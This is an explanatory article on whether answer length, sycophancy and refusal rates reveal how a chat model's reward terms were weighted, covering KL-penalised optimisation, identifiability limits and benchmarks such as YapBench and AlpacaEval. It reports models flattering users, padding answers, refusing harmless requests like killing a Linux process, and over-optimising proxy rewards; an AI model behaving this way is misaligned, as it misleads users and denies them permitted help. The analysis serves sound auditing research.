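# What answer length, flattery and refusal rates reveal about how a chat model was trained

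## Reward terms, and three behaviours an outsider can count

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Llama Chat, is a language model that a developer has trained to answer people in conversation. In the later stages of training, the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score usually combines several things, such as whether users like an answer, whether it is correct and whether it is safe. Chat models also have recognisable habits: they run on too long, flatter the user, or refuse harmless requests. These habits may result from the scoring. For example, a model may flatter users because its developer rewarded user approval too heavily. Whether anyone can infer this from the answers alone depends partly on how the training works.

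### From text predictor to chat model

In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes a huge quantity of text and learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The resulting model is not much use in conversation. The RLHF Book, a textbook by the researcher Nathan Lambert, compares how two models responded to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model from Meta, named George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had also been through the later training stages, gave a two-sentence answer.

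The developer next trains the model to imitate example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) call this the behaviourist approach in *RLHF Deciphered*. A developer who wants good summaries shows the model good summaries and doesn't have to define what makes them good. SFT involves no reward, but a model can still become long-winded or cautious by imitating examples that are.

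Preference training then works from comparisons between answers. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a number. The standard assumption, as Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, write it, is that the chance of people preferring answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ on prompt $x$ is

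$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Only the gap between the two rewards matters. A gap of 0.4 corresponds to a 60–40 split among raters, and a gap of 2.9 to a 95–5 split. The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the chat model towards whatever scored well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets to a similar place without a separate reward model, by training on the compared pairs themselves. Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the work, for instance by running tests on the code that the model wrote.

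Because a reward model is only an approximation of what people want, developers traditionally fit a brake. They take the model as it stood before reward optimisation (the starting model, often the SFT model) and subtract a penalty for moving away from it:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model. The KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that $\pi$ gives an answer and the probability that $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives it, averaged over answers that $\pi$ writes. The KL coefficient β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised, so a larger β means weaker optimisation.

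Some developers no longer penalise a model for drifting from a reference model during training. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* of the 2026 course that accompanies his book that this penalty is disappearing from recipes for models that use tools. The GLM-5 team removed it to speed up learning, and Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a penalty nor a reference model. Lambert connects the change with verifiable rewards, which he considers much less prone to over-optimisation than reward models. An outsider therefore also doesn't know whether a model was trained with the penalty, or how strong it was.

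### A reward as a weighted sum

So far $r$ has been a single number, but it usually has several ingredients. In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company describes reinforcement learning on signals from a variety of sources. It asks whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its Model Spec (its published account of how its models should behave), and whether users like them. The set of signals and their relative weighting, OpenAI adds, shape the behaviour that comes out at the end. The plainest way to write such a mixture is a weighted sum:

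$$r(x,y) = w_1\, r_{\text{approval}}(x,y) + w_2\, r_{\text{correct}}(x,y) + w_3\, r_{\text{safe}}(x,y) + \dots$$

Each $r$ on the right is a reward term, and each $w$ is its weight. OpenAI has not published its formula, and a real pipeline can be more complicated. A developer may check correctness only on mathematics and code, or may train on preferences in one stage and on verifiable rewards in the next, so that the rewards are never added into a single sum.

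Park and colleagues subtract a length penalty from a preference reward, giving $r(x,y) - \alpha|y|$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. In one of their dialogue experiments, α is 0.01, so a hundred extra tokens lower the reward by one point. Whether that is a large penalty depends on the difference in preference reward between a good answer and a poor one.

### Length, flattery, refusal

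A signature here means a behaviour that someone can count in a model's answers and take as a sign of how the developer trained it.

Length is the easiest of the three behaviours to count. If someone asks how long to hard-boil an egg, "About ten minutes" is enough. A padded answer adds an introduction on the versatility of eggs, a heading for each egg size, a warning that stoves differ, and a summary. Only length beyond what the question needs is evidence of how the model was trained, since a hard question can require a long answer.

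Flattery, which researchers call sycophancy, means agreeing with, praising or validating the user more than the facts or the quality of the work support. For example, a model flatters a user when it says their plan to post ice cream across the country in ordinary envelopes is a bold concept with real market potential. To count flattery, you need an independent standard of how good the idea is.

Over-refusal means declining harmless requests. For example, a user might ask how to "kill" a frozen process on a Linux computer, the ordinary term for stopping a program, and the model might decline to help with killing. Lambert reproduces two similar answers. One, from Llama 2 Chat in 2023, turned down the request, saying it is wrong to harm Linux processes "or any other living being". The other, from Claude 2.1, apologised for being unable to help with killing Python processes on a server.

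### The common reading, and where it came from

People commonly attribute each behaviour to one term in the summed reward. They attribute answer length to a preference reward, which is the score from a reward model trained on comparisons between answers. They attribute flattery to a reward for user approval, such as thumbs-up clicks, and refusals to a safety reward.

It goes back at least to an invited talk that John Schulman, then at OpenAI, gave at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023. In the abstract, Schulman (2023), *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, he describes RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the result people want and the one they get. He mentions no particular habit there, but Lambert reported in his newsletter Interconnects (*Specifying objectives in RLHF*) that Schulman had shared some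 symptoms of over-optimisation in ChatGPT. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in the position paper *The Alignment Ceiling*, credit the talk and list verbosity, self-doubt, refusals, repeated phrases and hedging. They argue that the reward model overvalues phrases that do nothing for the user, and that the optimiser exploits this. They also note that people at the time informally blamed "too much RLHF".

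They do not name flattery as a symptom, but Lambert's later lists include it under pandering, along with self-doubt and over-apologising. In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert calls the whole collection "recurring signatures" of early chat models.

All of this is a claim about over-optimisation in general, though. Matching each habit to its own reward term is a further step, and Lambert's own explanations fit it badly. He attributes length to raters, who find longer answers more thorough and trustworthy, and flattery to preference data that overvalue supportive, confident answers relative to accurate ones. Both explanations depend on the same comparisons, so length and flattery could easily have a single source. He rejects the popular diagnosis of refusals. He thinks they largely reflect an overly cautious period of development, when safety was one of the things developers could actually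 steer with RLHF, and that what the developer put around the model, such as its system prompt, also played a part. In the RLHF Book he calls it an open research question which kind of training error produces which failure, so he is much more careful than his lists suggest.

### What "pushed too far" can mean

The common reading also leaves "too far" undefined. Take the ice-cream plan again, with two candidate answers and two reward terms. The frank answer earns 1 point for approval and 3 for correctness, the flattering one 2 and 1.5. Training favours whichever total is higher. (The numbers are invented.)

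| Set-up | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights of 1 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Weight on approval doubled | 5 | 5.5 |
| Weights equal, approval scored on a scale twice as large | 5 | 5.5 |
| Weight on correctness halved | 2.5 | 2.75 |

Doubling the weight on approval tips the balance towards flattery. Keeping the weight the same but using an approval scorer whose numbers run twice as large has an identical effect, because only the product of weight and scale enters the sum. A developer can shift the balance this way by accident. Suppose raters agree 95 times in 100 about which answer is safer but only 60 times in 100 about which is better written. By the preference formula above, a typical gap is then 2.9 points on safety and 0.4 on style, so at equal weights safety counts about seven times as much, unless someone rescales the scores first. Lambert writes that reinforcement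 learning "will always optimize the easiest objective to move", a related idea that he offers only as an intuition.

The last row of the table does not fit the common reading well. The approval term stayed the same, but the term opposing it got weaker, so the flattering answer still earned the higher total reward. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the flattering GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025. In all these cases, dominance means that one reward term determines behaviour at the expense of the others, whether because of its weight, its scale or the weakness of what opposes it.

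Answers can also get worse because training goes on too long, even if nobody changes the weights on the reward terms. According to Lambert, Schulman defines over-optimisation as pursuing a proxy in a way that first improves the true objective and then worsens it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on comparisons the gold model had labelled, then trained the language model only against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the gold score peaked and then fell.

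Loosening the limit on how far training can move a model from its starting point has a similar effect. In DPO, a smaller β loosens this limit. Park and colleagues trained DPO models on human comparisons of dialogue answers in which the preferred answer was only slightly longer on average, 79.6 tokens against 75.7. The models' own answers were about twice as long as those in the data, and with the same comparisons and training method, they got longer as β got smaller. A wordy model could therefore come from a heavily weighted preference term or from a small β, and the word count would be much the same.

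A reward term can also measure the wrong thing. A safety scorer that penalises any answer containing "kill" will penalise correct advice about Linux, even at a modest weight and early in training. Reward models are imprecise even at predicting human choices, which is what they are built to do. Lambert and Calandra put their accuracy on held-out choices at 60 to 75 per cent at best in practice. A perfect fit would still only reproduce the preferences of paid raters in a controlled setting, which may not be what users want.

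Strictly speaking, only the cases of weight, scale and counterweight count as dominance. The distinction matters when fixing a model. A developer can correct a weight or a scale by changing one number. Over-long training requires an earlier stop or a larger β, and a scorer that measures the wrong thing requires new data, whatever its weight.

### What an outside auditor can see

An outside auditor can send prompts and read answers. They can ask the same question a thousand times, change one word in it, add that the user is proud of the idea, or compare two versions of a model while both are still available. They cannot see the network's parameters, the training data, the reward terms and their weights, the value of β, the number of training steps, or the model as it stood before each training stage.

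The auditor often cannot test the model by itself. A chat product may put a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) before every conversation, and Lambert points out that modern products also run separate safety filters, which can intercept a prompt before the model receives it. A refusal from such a product may come from a filter, in which case it is not evidence about the chat model's reward.

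People still want to infer a model's rewards from its habits because developers mostly don't disclose the rewards. If habits did reveal them, a regulator or a business customer could check what a developer had rewarded without the developer's cooperation. Lambert wrote that at the 2023 conference, company after company told him that clever reward design was behind much of their success and that they could not talk about it on the record. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) proposed auditing and disclosure standards for systems trained this way. In its 2025 account, OpenAI names some of its reward signals and concedes that the release notes for its update told users too little, but it doesn't give the weight of any signal.

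## Theory: how a reward term changes behaviour, and why the step is hard to reverse

Training with a KL penalty has an exact mathematical optimum, so anyone who knows the reward, the starting model and β can calculate, at least in the ideal case, how the finished model will behave. An auditor has to work backwards from the behaviour to the reward, and many different rewards lead to the same behaviour.

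### The optimum of penalised training

Suppose that training runs until it reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty, and that the network can represent any distribution over answers. The finished model then gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

Training multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then divides by $Z(x)$, the average of that factor over the starting model's answers, so that the probabilities add up to one. The resulting model $\pi^*$ is optimal because the objective for a single prompt can be written as $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every model $\pi$, and the second is never positive and reaches zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

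When you compare two answers to the same prompt, $Z$ cancels, and for a given β the change in their relative likelihood depends only on the gap between their rewards. With β at 1, a gap of 3 points makes the higher-scoring answer about 20 times more likely relative to the other than it was before. With β at 0.5, the same gap makes it about 400 times more likely. An answer the starting model never gives still has zero probability after training, whatever its reward.

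Real training only approximates the formula. The usual algorithms come close when they run near to convergence on a sufficiently flexible network. The formula doesn't apply to recipes that have dropped the penalty, because the optimal model then always gives a top-scoring answer, and what the trained model does depends on when the developer stopped. The formula is best used to see in which direction a reward changes behaviour.

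### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this optimum to work out when training makes a behaviour more frequent. (Their β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the one here. Their 2 is 0.5 in this notation.) Let $g(x,y)$ be any measure of behaviour, such as the number of tokens in an answer, or 1 if the answer flatters and 0 if it doesn't. Their Theorem 1 is then

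$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\big(g,\; e^{\,r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

The left side is the change in the behaviour's average on one prompt. By the formula for the optimum, the finished model's average of $g$ equals the starting model's average of $g\,e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the starting model's average of $g$ leaves a fraction whose numerator is the covariance of $g$ and $e^{r/\beta}$ under the starting model, and whose denominator is $Z$. Since $Z$ is positive, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when this covariance is positive.

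Training can make a behaviour more common even when no reward term directly favours it. If the starting model's longer answers are also more often correct, a reward for correctness alone will make answers longer. An auditor would then be wrong to attribute the extra length to a reward for length or to raters who like long answers.

The starting model also limits how much a behaviour can move. For a yes-or-no behaviour that the starting model shows at rate $p$, the covariance contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is 50 per cent and zero when $p$ is 0 or 100 per cent. Suppose every flattering answer scores 1 point more than every plain one, and β is 1. A flattery rate of 20 per cent then rises to 40 per cent, but a rate of 1 per cent rises only to 2.7 per cent. The reward advantage is the same in both cases, but a table of final rates would make the first model look much worse.

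Training weights each answer by exp(reward/β), though, so a few very high-scoring answers can outweigh a low average. In an invented example, plain answers all earn 0 points, while 99 in 100 flattering answers earn −1 and the other earns +4. Averaged over the starting model's answers, flattery scores lower than plain answers. Starting from 20 per cent, flattery falls to 14 per cent at β = 2, but it is 19 per cent at β = 1 and 88 per cent at β = 0.5, because lowering β gives the rare high-scoring answers much more weight. Shapira and colleagues prove that such a reversal can happen.

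When optimisation is weak, the complication disappears, and the change in a behaviour is roughly its covariance with the plain reward, divided by β. For a yes-or-no behaviour, the direction of the change depends only on whether answers with the behaviour have a higher or lower average reward than answers without it.

### Four causes of one flattery rate

For a worked example, assume that the reward differs only between flattering and plain answers and is constant within each group. This removes the rare high scorers, and the theorem reduces to a sum on the log-odds scale (the log-odds of a rate $p$ is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$):

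$$\text{log-odds after} = \text{log-odds before} + \frac{\text{reward gap}}{\beta}$$

Suppose 20 per cent of the starting model's answers flatter the user. The reward is the sum of a user-approval term, which gives a flattering answer 2 points more than a plain one, and a primary term for correctness and the rest of the job, which gives it 1 point less. If both weights are 1 and β is 1, a flattering answer earns 2 − 1 = 1 point more overall. Its log-odds therefore rise by 1, from −1.39 to −0.39, and the finished model flatters in about 40 per cent of its answers.

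Now suppose that an auditor measures 60 per cent. Any one of four changes would produce it.

| What changed | Starting rate | Reward gap divided by β | Finished rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the original set-up) | 20% | (2 − 1) / 1 = 1 | 40% |
| Approval weight raised to 1.4 | 20% | (2.8 − 1) / 1 = 1.8 | 60% |
| Primary weight cut to 0.2 | 20% | (2 − 0.2) / 1 = 1.8 | 60% |
| β lowered to 0.56 | 20% | (2 − 1) / 0.56 ≈ 1.8 | 60% |
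| Different starting model | 36% | (2 − 1) / 1 = 1 | 60% |

Only the first two changes are cases of dominance. With β at 0.56, the developer optimised the original mixture harder. In the last row, the rewards and the penalty are unchanged, and the model was already more flattering before reward optimisation began, perhaps because the example answers used in SFT were effusive.

A developer can make flattery more common without training on the reward. In best-of-N sampling, a product draws several answers from a model and displays the one with the highest reward. With four answers from the unmodified starting model, the user sees flattery whenever at least one of them flatters, which happens 59 per cent of the time.

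The example also assumes that the approval term is the one that favours flattery, but an ordinary preference reward can favour it too, without any thumbs-up data. Shapira and colleagues show that if raters' choices follow the standard preference formula and the reward model fits them perfectly, the average reward gap between flattering and plain answers equals the average log-odds of raters picking the flattering one. Raters who pick it 73 times in 100 therefore produce a gap of 1 point. A majority for flattery doesn't guarantee a positive gap. For example, if the flattering answer wins 60–40 against nine plain answers in ten but loses 1–99 to the tenth, which is superb, the average log-odds are slightly negative and weak optimisation reduces flattery.

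There is still some reason to suspect user approval in particular, because thumbs-up clicks come from the person who wrote the prompt. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is stronger when that person rates the answer, since people favour answers that match their own beliefs.

The weight at which approval becomes excessive depends on the rest of the reward. If the primary weight had been 2, an approval weight of 1.4 would have left flattery at 36 per cent, lower than in the original set-up. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) found this dependence in real training runs, in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*. They trained on combinations of reward models and looked for the point at which pushing one component higher began to make the answers worse. That point shifted with the other components, and the correlation between components affected it markedly.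 To keep the answers from getting worse, they capped each component at its useful level and let the weights adjust during training, so a model trained that way has no single set of weights for an auditor to recover.

### Would three behaviours separate the causes?

An auditor cannot tell from a flattery rate alone which of the four causes produced it. The auditor can also measure length and refusals, which the four causes should affect differently. Lowering β scales every log-odds shift by the same factor. Changing the weight on one reward term shifts each behaviour's log-odds in proportion to the points that term adds or subtracts when an answer shows the behaviour.

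We can test this with an example in which the approval term gives padding a reward of +1 and refusing harmless requests −1, because users dislike being turned away. The primary term, which here includes safety, gives padding −0.5 and refusal +1.5. The starting model pads half its answers and refuses 10 per cent of harmless requests. For simplicity, we assume that the three behaviours occur independently and that their rewards add up.

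| What changed | Padded | Flattering | Refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 40% | 15% |
| Approval weight raised to 1.4 | 71% | 60% | 11% |
| Primary weight cut to 0.2 | 71% | 60% | 5% |
| β lowered to 0.56 | 71% | 60% | 21% |
| Starting flattery rate of 36% | 62% | 60% | 15% |

The profile does separate the causes, mostly through refusals. Padding doesn't help tell the first three changes apart, because its scores are half those of flattery in both terms, so any change to the weights or to β moves the two behaviours together. A third behaviour helps only if the ratio between its scores in the two terms is different.

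The rates in the table are not enough to identify the training change that produced them, however. Suppose the starting model refused 19 per cent of harmless requests instead of 10. Raising the approval weight to 1.4 then gives 71, 60 and 21 per cent, the same as the row for β. The same three figures result if the starting model refused 10 per cent but the approval term subtracted only 0.43 points for a refusal. An outside auditor knows neither the starting rates nor the points each reward term gives each behaviour. Measuring more behaviours makes the problem worse, because with two reward terms each new behaviour adds one measurement and three unknowns (its starting rate and the points it gets from each term).

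An auditor with access to two versions of the same model can learn more by comparing them. If both came from the same starting model, that model's rates cancel when you subtract one version's log-odds from the other's. Raising the approval weight by 0.4 changes the log-odds of padding, flattery and refusal by 0.4, 0.8 and −0.4, which is 0.4 times the reward the approval term gives each behaviour. Cutting the primary weight to 0.2 changes them by 0.4, 0.8 and −1.2, and lowering β changes them by about 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. An auditor who assumes that users dislike refusals could then say that a joint rise in flattery and refusals doesn't look like the effect of a heavier approval weight. That conclusion is useful, but it also depends on the two versions sharing a starting model, which an outsider can't verify.

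The assumption that behaviours occur independently is also too kind. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, work through an idealised case in which behaviours are continuous quantities with a joint normal distribution under the starting model, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. The average shifts are then

$$\text{shift} = \frac{\Sigma\, c}{\beta}$$

where $c$ lists the reward per unit of each behaviour and $\Sigma$ is the starting model's covariance matrix, which records how the behaviours vary together. If longer answers flatter more, with a correlation of 0.3, a reward for length alone that lengthens answers by one standard deviation also raises flattery by 0.3 standard deviations. An auditor would see two signatures and might look for two causes.

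The sign of such a correlation is hard to guess. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for differences between models and prompts. If a starting model has the same pattern, rewarding length will make it less flattering. These were finished models, so their starting models may have had a different pattern, and when the researchers asked separately for a simple verdict, the link between verdict and length was not reliable. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that flattery and length rise together.

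### What no number of answers can settle

Even if the auditor could collect unlimited answers and so knew the exact probability of every answer to every prompt, they could not determine some things about the reward.

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study how precisely infinite data can determine a reward. One of their theorems covers agents that take many actions in sequence and choose better actions more often, with a known degree of randomness. The complete behaviour of such an agent determines its reward except for two kinds of change. One, potential shaping, adds a bonus for reaching a situation and takes it back on leaving, so it doesn't change which action is best. The other moves reward between the possible outcomes of a single action while keeping the average the same.

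Potential shaping is simpler for a chat model that receives one prompt and gives one answer, because nothing follows the answer. Lamparth and colleagues point out that it then reduces to adding a constant that depends only on the prompt. If a developer added 10 points to every answer about posting ice cream, good or bad, the trained model would be the same, because the factor $e^{10/\beta}$ appears in both the numerator and $Z$ and cancels. The answers can therefore show how the reward ranks replies to one prompt, but not whether it scores the whole topic high or low.

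If that were the only gap, auditors would be in a good position. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

DPO is built on this equation. Someone who had both models and knew β could calculate the total reward of any answer, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt. An outside auditor lacks most of these inputs.

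Without β, the auditor cannot know the scale of the reward, because multiplying the reward by some number has the same effect as dividing β by it. In the flattery example, raising both weights to 1.8 trains the same model as lowering β to 0.56, so saying that the rewards were too large is equivalent to saying that the penalty was too weak.

Without the starting model, any bounded reward is compatible with the finished model. For any such reward, dividing the finished model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescaling the results to add up to one gives a starting model from which that reward would have produced the finished model exactly. A reward that severely penalised flattery is thus compatible with a flattering chat model, if the starting model flattered even more. Many of these hypothetical starting models would be absurd, and an auditor can reject them using outside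 knowledge, for example from base models that a developer has published. But then the conclusion about the reward depends on that knowledge as much as on the answers. Practical attempts to recover rewards from behaviour have to make assumptions of this sort.

Even if an auditor recovered the total reward perfectly, they would not know whether one term dominates. A total gap of 1.8 points in favour of flattery could be 2.8 − 1 or 2 − 0.2. To separate the terms, the auditor has to know how at least one of them scores the answers by itself.

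Strong optimisation makes the reward even harder to infer, because it erases information. Skalse and colleagues show that an agent that always takes a best action reveals much less about its reward than one that sometimes takes worse actions. The first agent's choices show only which actions are best, not how much worse the others are. For a chat model, the difference between flattering 99 per cent and 99.9 per cent of the time is 2.3 on the log-odds scale, more than the whole gap in the example above. In a thousand answers, that is the difference between ten answers without flattery and one. So the models with the most extreme habits, which are the most likely to be audited, are also those whose answers contain the least information about the size of the reward.

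These results assume infinite data and an agent that follows the assumed rule exactly. A real auditor has neither, and Skalse and colleagues list both assumptions as limitations.

### A bias removed, or a bias moved

Developers also correct rewards when they notice a bad habit. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest correction that keeps training from increasing flattery. It is a fixed penalty on each flattering answer. In the worked example, a penalty of 1 point returns the flattery rate to its starting 20 per cent, while the approval term keeps its weight of 1. An auditor who finds an ordinary level of flattery can't conclude that the developer gave user approval little weight, because a penalty may be cancelling its effect.

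When a developer removes one bias from a reward, the model can stop exploiting the corrected feature and exploit a related one more. Lamparth and colleagues call this failure reward bias substitution. In one of their training runs, a length penalty shortened the answers but also made the model overconfident and less accurate.

They prove two theorems about whether tests can detect this. The first concerns scores that compare the reward before and after the edit on a test set of prompts and answers fixed in advance. No such score can distinguish a successful correction from a relocated bias or an overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof varies only the starting model and keeps the reward, the edit, the test set and β the same. The score depends only on what stayed the same, so it is identical every time, even though the trained models differ.

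The formula for average shifts makes this concrete. Suppose a reward gives 1 point each for length and quality, plus something for a confident tone, and the developer removes the part for length. Only quality matters to users. With β at 1 and everything in standard deviations, the outcome depends on how length correlates with the other two under the starting model (the numbers are again invented):

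| Length and confidence | Length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Bias removed |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | Better answers, but a second bias has grown |
| −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | −0.3 | Bias relocated, worse answers |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

In the two middle rows, the starting model's longer answers hedge more, so the reward for length also reduced confidence. When the developer removes the length reward, confidence rises, even though the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

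The second theorem shows that testers can tell these outcomes apart if they also examine the answers written by models optimised with the original reward and with the edited one. They need to know only whether average true quality rose or fell, and whether the average level of any other unwanted behaviour on their list changed. The guarantee covers only the behaviours on that list. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to certify a clean success. Twelve showed improved quality in the optimised model's own answers but didn't report what happened to the other behaviours.

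Both theorems are about a known edit to a reward, so only part of them applies to an outside auditor. The first concerns tests of the reward on answers chosen in advance, which an auditor doesn't run. Auditors read what the trained model writes, which is the right place to look. The dependence on the starting model still applies, since the same edit can lead to four different outcomes. So does the advice to count several behaviours before and after the edit. An auditor with two versions of a model can find, for example, that answers got shorter while confidence rose.

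The auditor still can't tell why behaviour changed between two public releases. The second theorem classifies the effects of a known edit, and it covers only models that differ in that edit alone. Public releases may differ in their starting model, β, training data and several reward terms at once. The auditor also has no direct measure of true quality, though accuracy is a fair substitute on factual questions. If length falls between releases while flattery and refusals hold steady, the pressure may have moved to something nobody was measuring, such as a confident tone or heavy formatting.

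## Measurement studies: counting length, flattery and refusals without access to the model

An auditor can measure length, flattery and refusals in two versions of a model using only prompts and answers. But these measures can also rise because the test questions changed, the model was unsure of its facts, or the labellers made mistakes. The auditor has to rule out these causes before drawing any conclusion about rewards.

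### Length

The obvious way to measure answer length is to average it over a fixed list of prompts, and characters or words are safer units than tokens. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (DatologyAI, 2026) points out that tokens are a bad unit for comparing models from different developers, because models divide the same text into tokens differently.

The list of prompts has to stay the same from one measurement to the next. Suppose a model answers quick questions in 50 tokens and essay requests in 600. If 80 per cent of the prompts are quick questions, its mean answer length is 160 tokens. If only 60 per cent are quick questions the following year, the mean is 270, although the model hasn't changed. If the developer also trims the answers to 40 and 500 tokens that year, the mean still rises by 40 per cent, from 160 to 224, even though both kinds of answer became shorter.

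A correlation calculated across many prompts also mixes a preference for longer answers with differences between the prompts. Lamparth and colleagues measured how closely the scores of five reward models followed answer length. The average size of the correlation was 0.32 when they pooled answers to many different prompts, but only 0.10 among 64 candidate answers to the same prompt.

Even with fixed prompts, the auditor needs to know how long a good answer would be. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, deal with this by using only prompts for which a short answer is best. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 of them: 60 empty or unclear messages, such as a row of dots or the single word "help", 126 factual questions with one short answer, and 118 requests for a single line of code. For each prompt, they wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and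 clear. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", 13 characters. A model's excess on a prompt is

$$\text{excess} = \max(0,\; L - B)$$

where $L$ is the length of its answer in characters and $B$ the length of the shortest good answer. The overall score is the average of the three groups' medians, so a few enormous answers can't determine it, and neither can the group with the most prompts.

Borisov and colleagues ran 76 models without a system prompt and found that padding depended heavily on the kind of request. GLM-4.7's median excess was 138.5 characters on unclear messages but only 2 on code, while GPT-4's was 44 on unclear messages and 81.5 on code. A general push towards long answers doesn't explain this pattern by itself. The overall scores can also be imprecise. GLM-4.7's was 66 characters, plus or minus 41, a range that includes every other score in the top ten except the best.

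The benchmark doesn't check whether answers are correct, on the grounds that the factual and coding tasks are trivial for these models. It also leaves out formatting characters, so the asterisks that make text bold don't add to an answer's measured length. Excess length also has causes other than a reward for length. Borisov and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that models often write more than they need to when they are uncertain, and that the wordier answers are often less accurate. To test for this, an auditor can check whether the padding is concentrated on questions that the model gets wrong.

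An older approach removes the effect of length from a quality score. The AlpacaEval benchmark gives 805 instructions to the model under test and to a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, compares the two answers, and the win rate is the average probability that it prefers the tested model's answer. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily length changes the win rate. The baseline model scores 50 per cent against its own ordinary answers by definition, but it scored 22.9 per cent when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when asked for as much detail as possible.

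Their correction is a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from three things:

$$P(\text{judge prefers the model}) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{model} + \phi \tanh(\Delta/s) + \text{instruction}\big)$$

The first term is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is its standard deviation, and $\phi$ is how much the judge's verdict on this model depends on length. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference has little more effect than a large one. The third term accounts for the model handling some instructions better than others. Dubois and colleagues fit the regression, set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long.

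With this correction, the baseline model's score ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 per cent under the same instructions. The ranking of models also came closer to that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two anonymous answers. The rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the evidence for that improvement is weak (p = 0.07). The correction did not remove the effect of length entirely, as *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate still varied from 23 to 29 per cent when the requested length changed.

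A corrected win rate measures how good a model's answers look at equal length, but not how long they are. An auditor can learn more from how the model's rank changes after the correction. Dubois and colleagues found that proprietary models, which often wrote shorter answers, generally rose, while the biggest falls were among open models trained with RLHF. They consider this consistent with developers having exploited the benchmark's bias toward length. If so, the long answers came from tuning models to an automated judge, and an auditor would be wrong to attribute them to human raters or users.

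### Flattery

Researchers mostly test flattery in one of three ways. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) uses all three on the same models.

Perez and colleagues devised the first, which measures agreement with an opinion. The user describes their background and beliefs, then asks which of two positions the model supports on a question of politics, philosophy or language research. The score is the percentage of answers that match the user's view.

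Agreement isn't flattery if the model would have given the same answer to anyone. Suppose a model supports a policy 85 per cent of the time when the user supports it, and 75 per cent of the time when the user opposes it. The user's opinion changes the rate of support by only 10 percentage points. But if nine in ten of the test's users support the policy, the model agrees with the user 79 per cent of the time, which makes it look much more flattering than it is. To measure the effect of the user's opinion, an auditor should ask the same question with user biographies that suggest opposite opinions, and report the difference.

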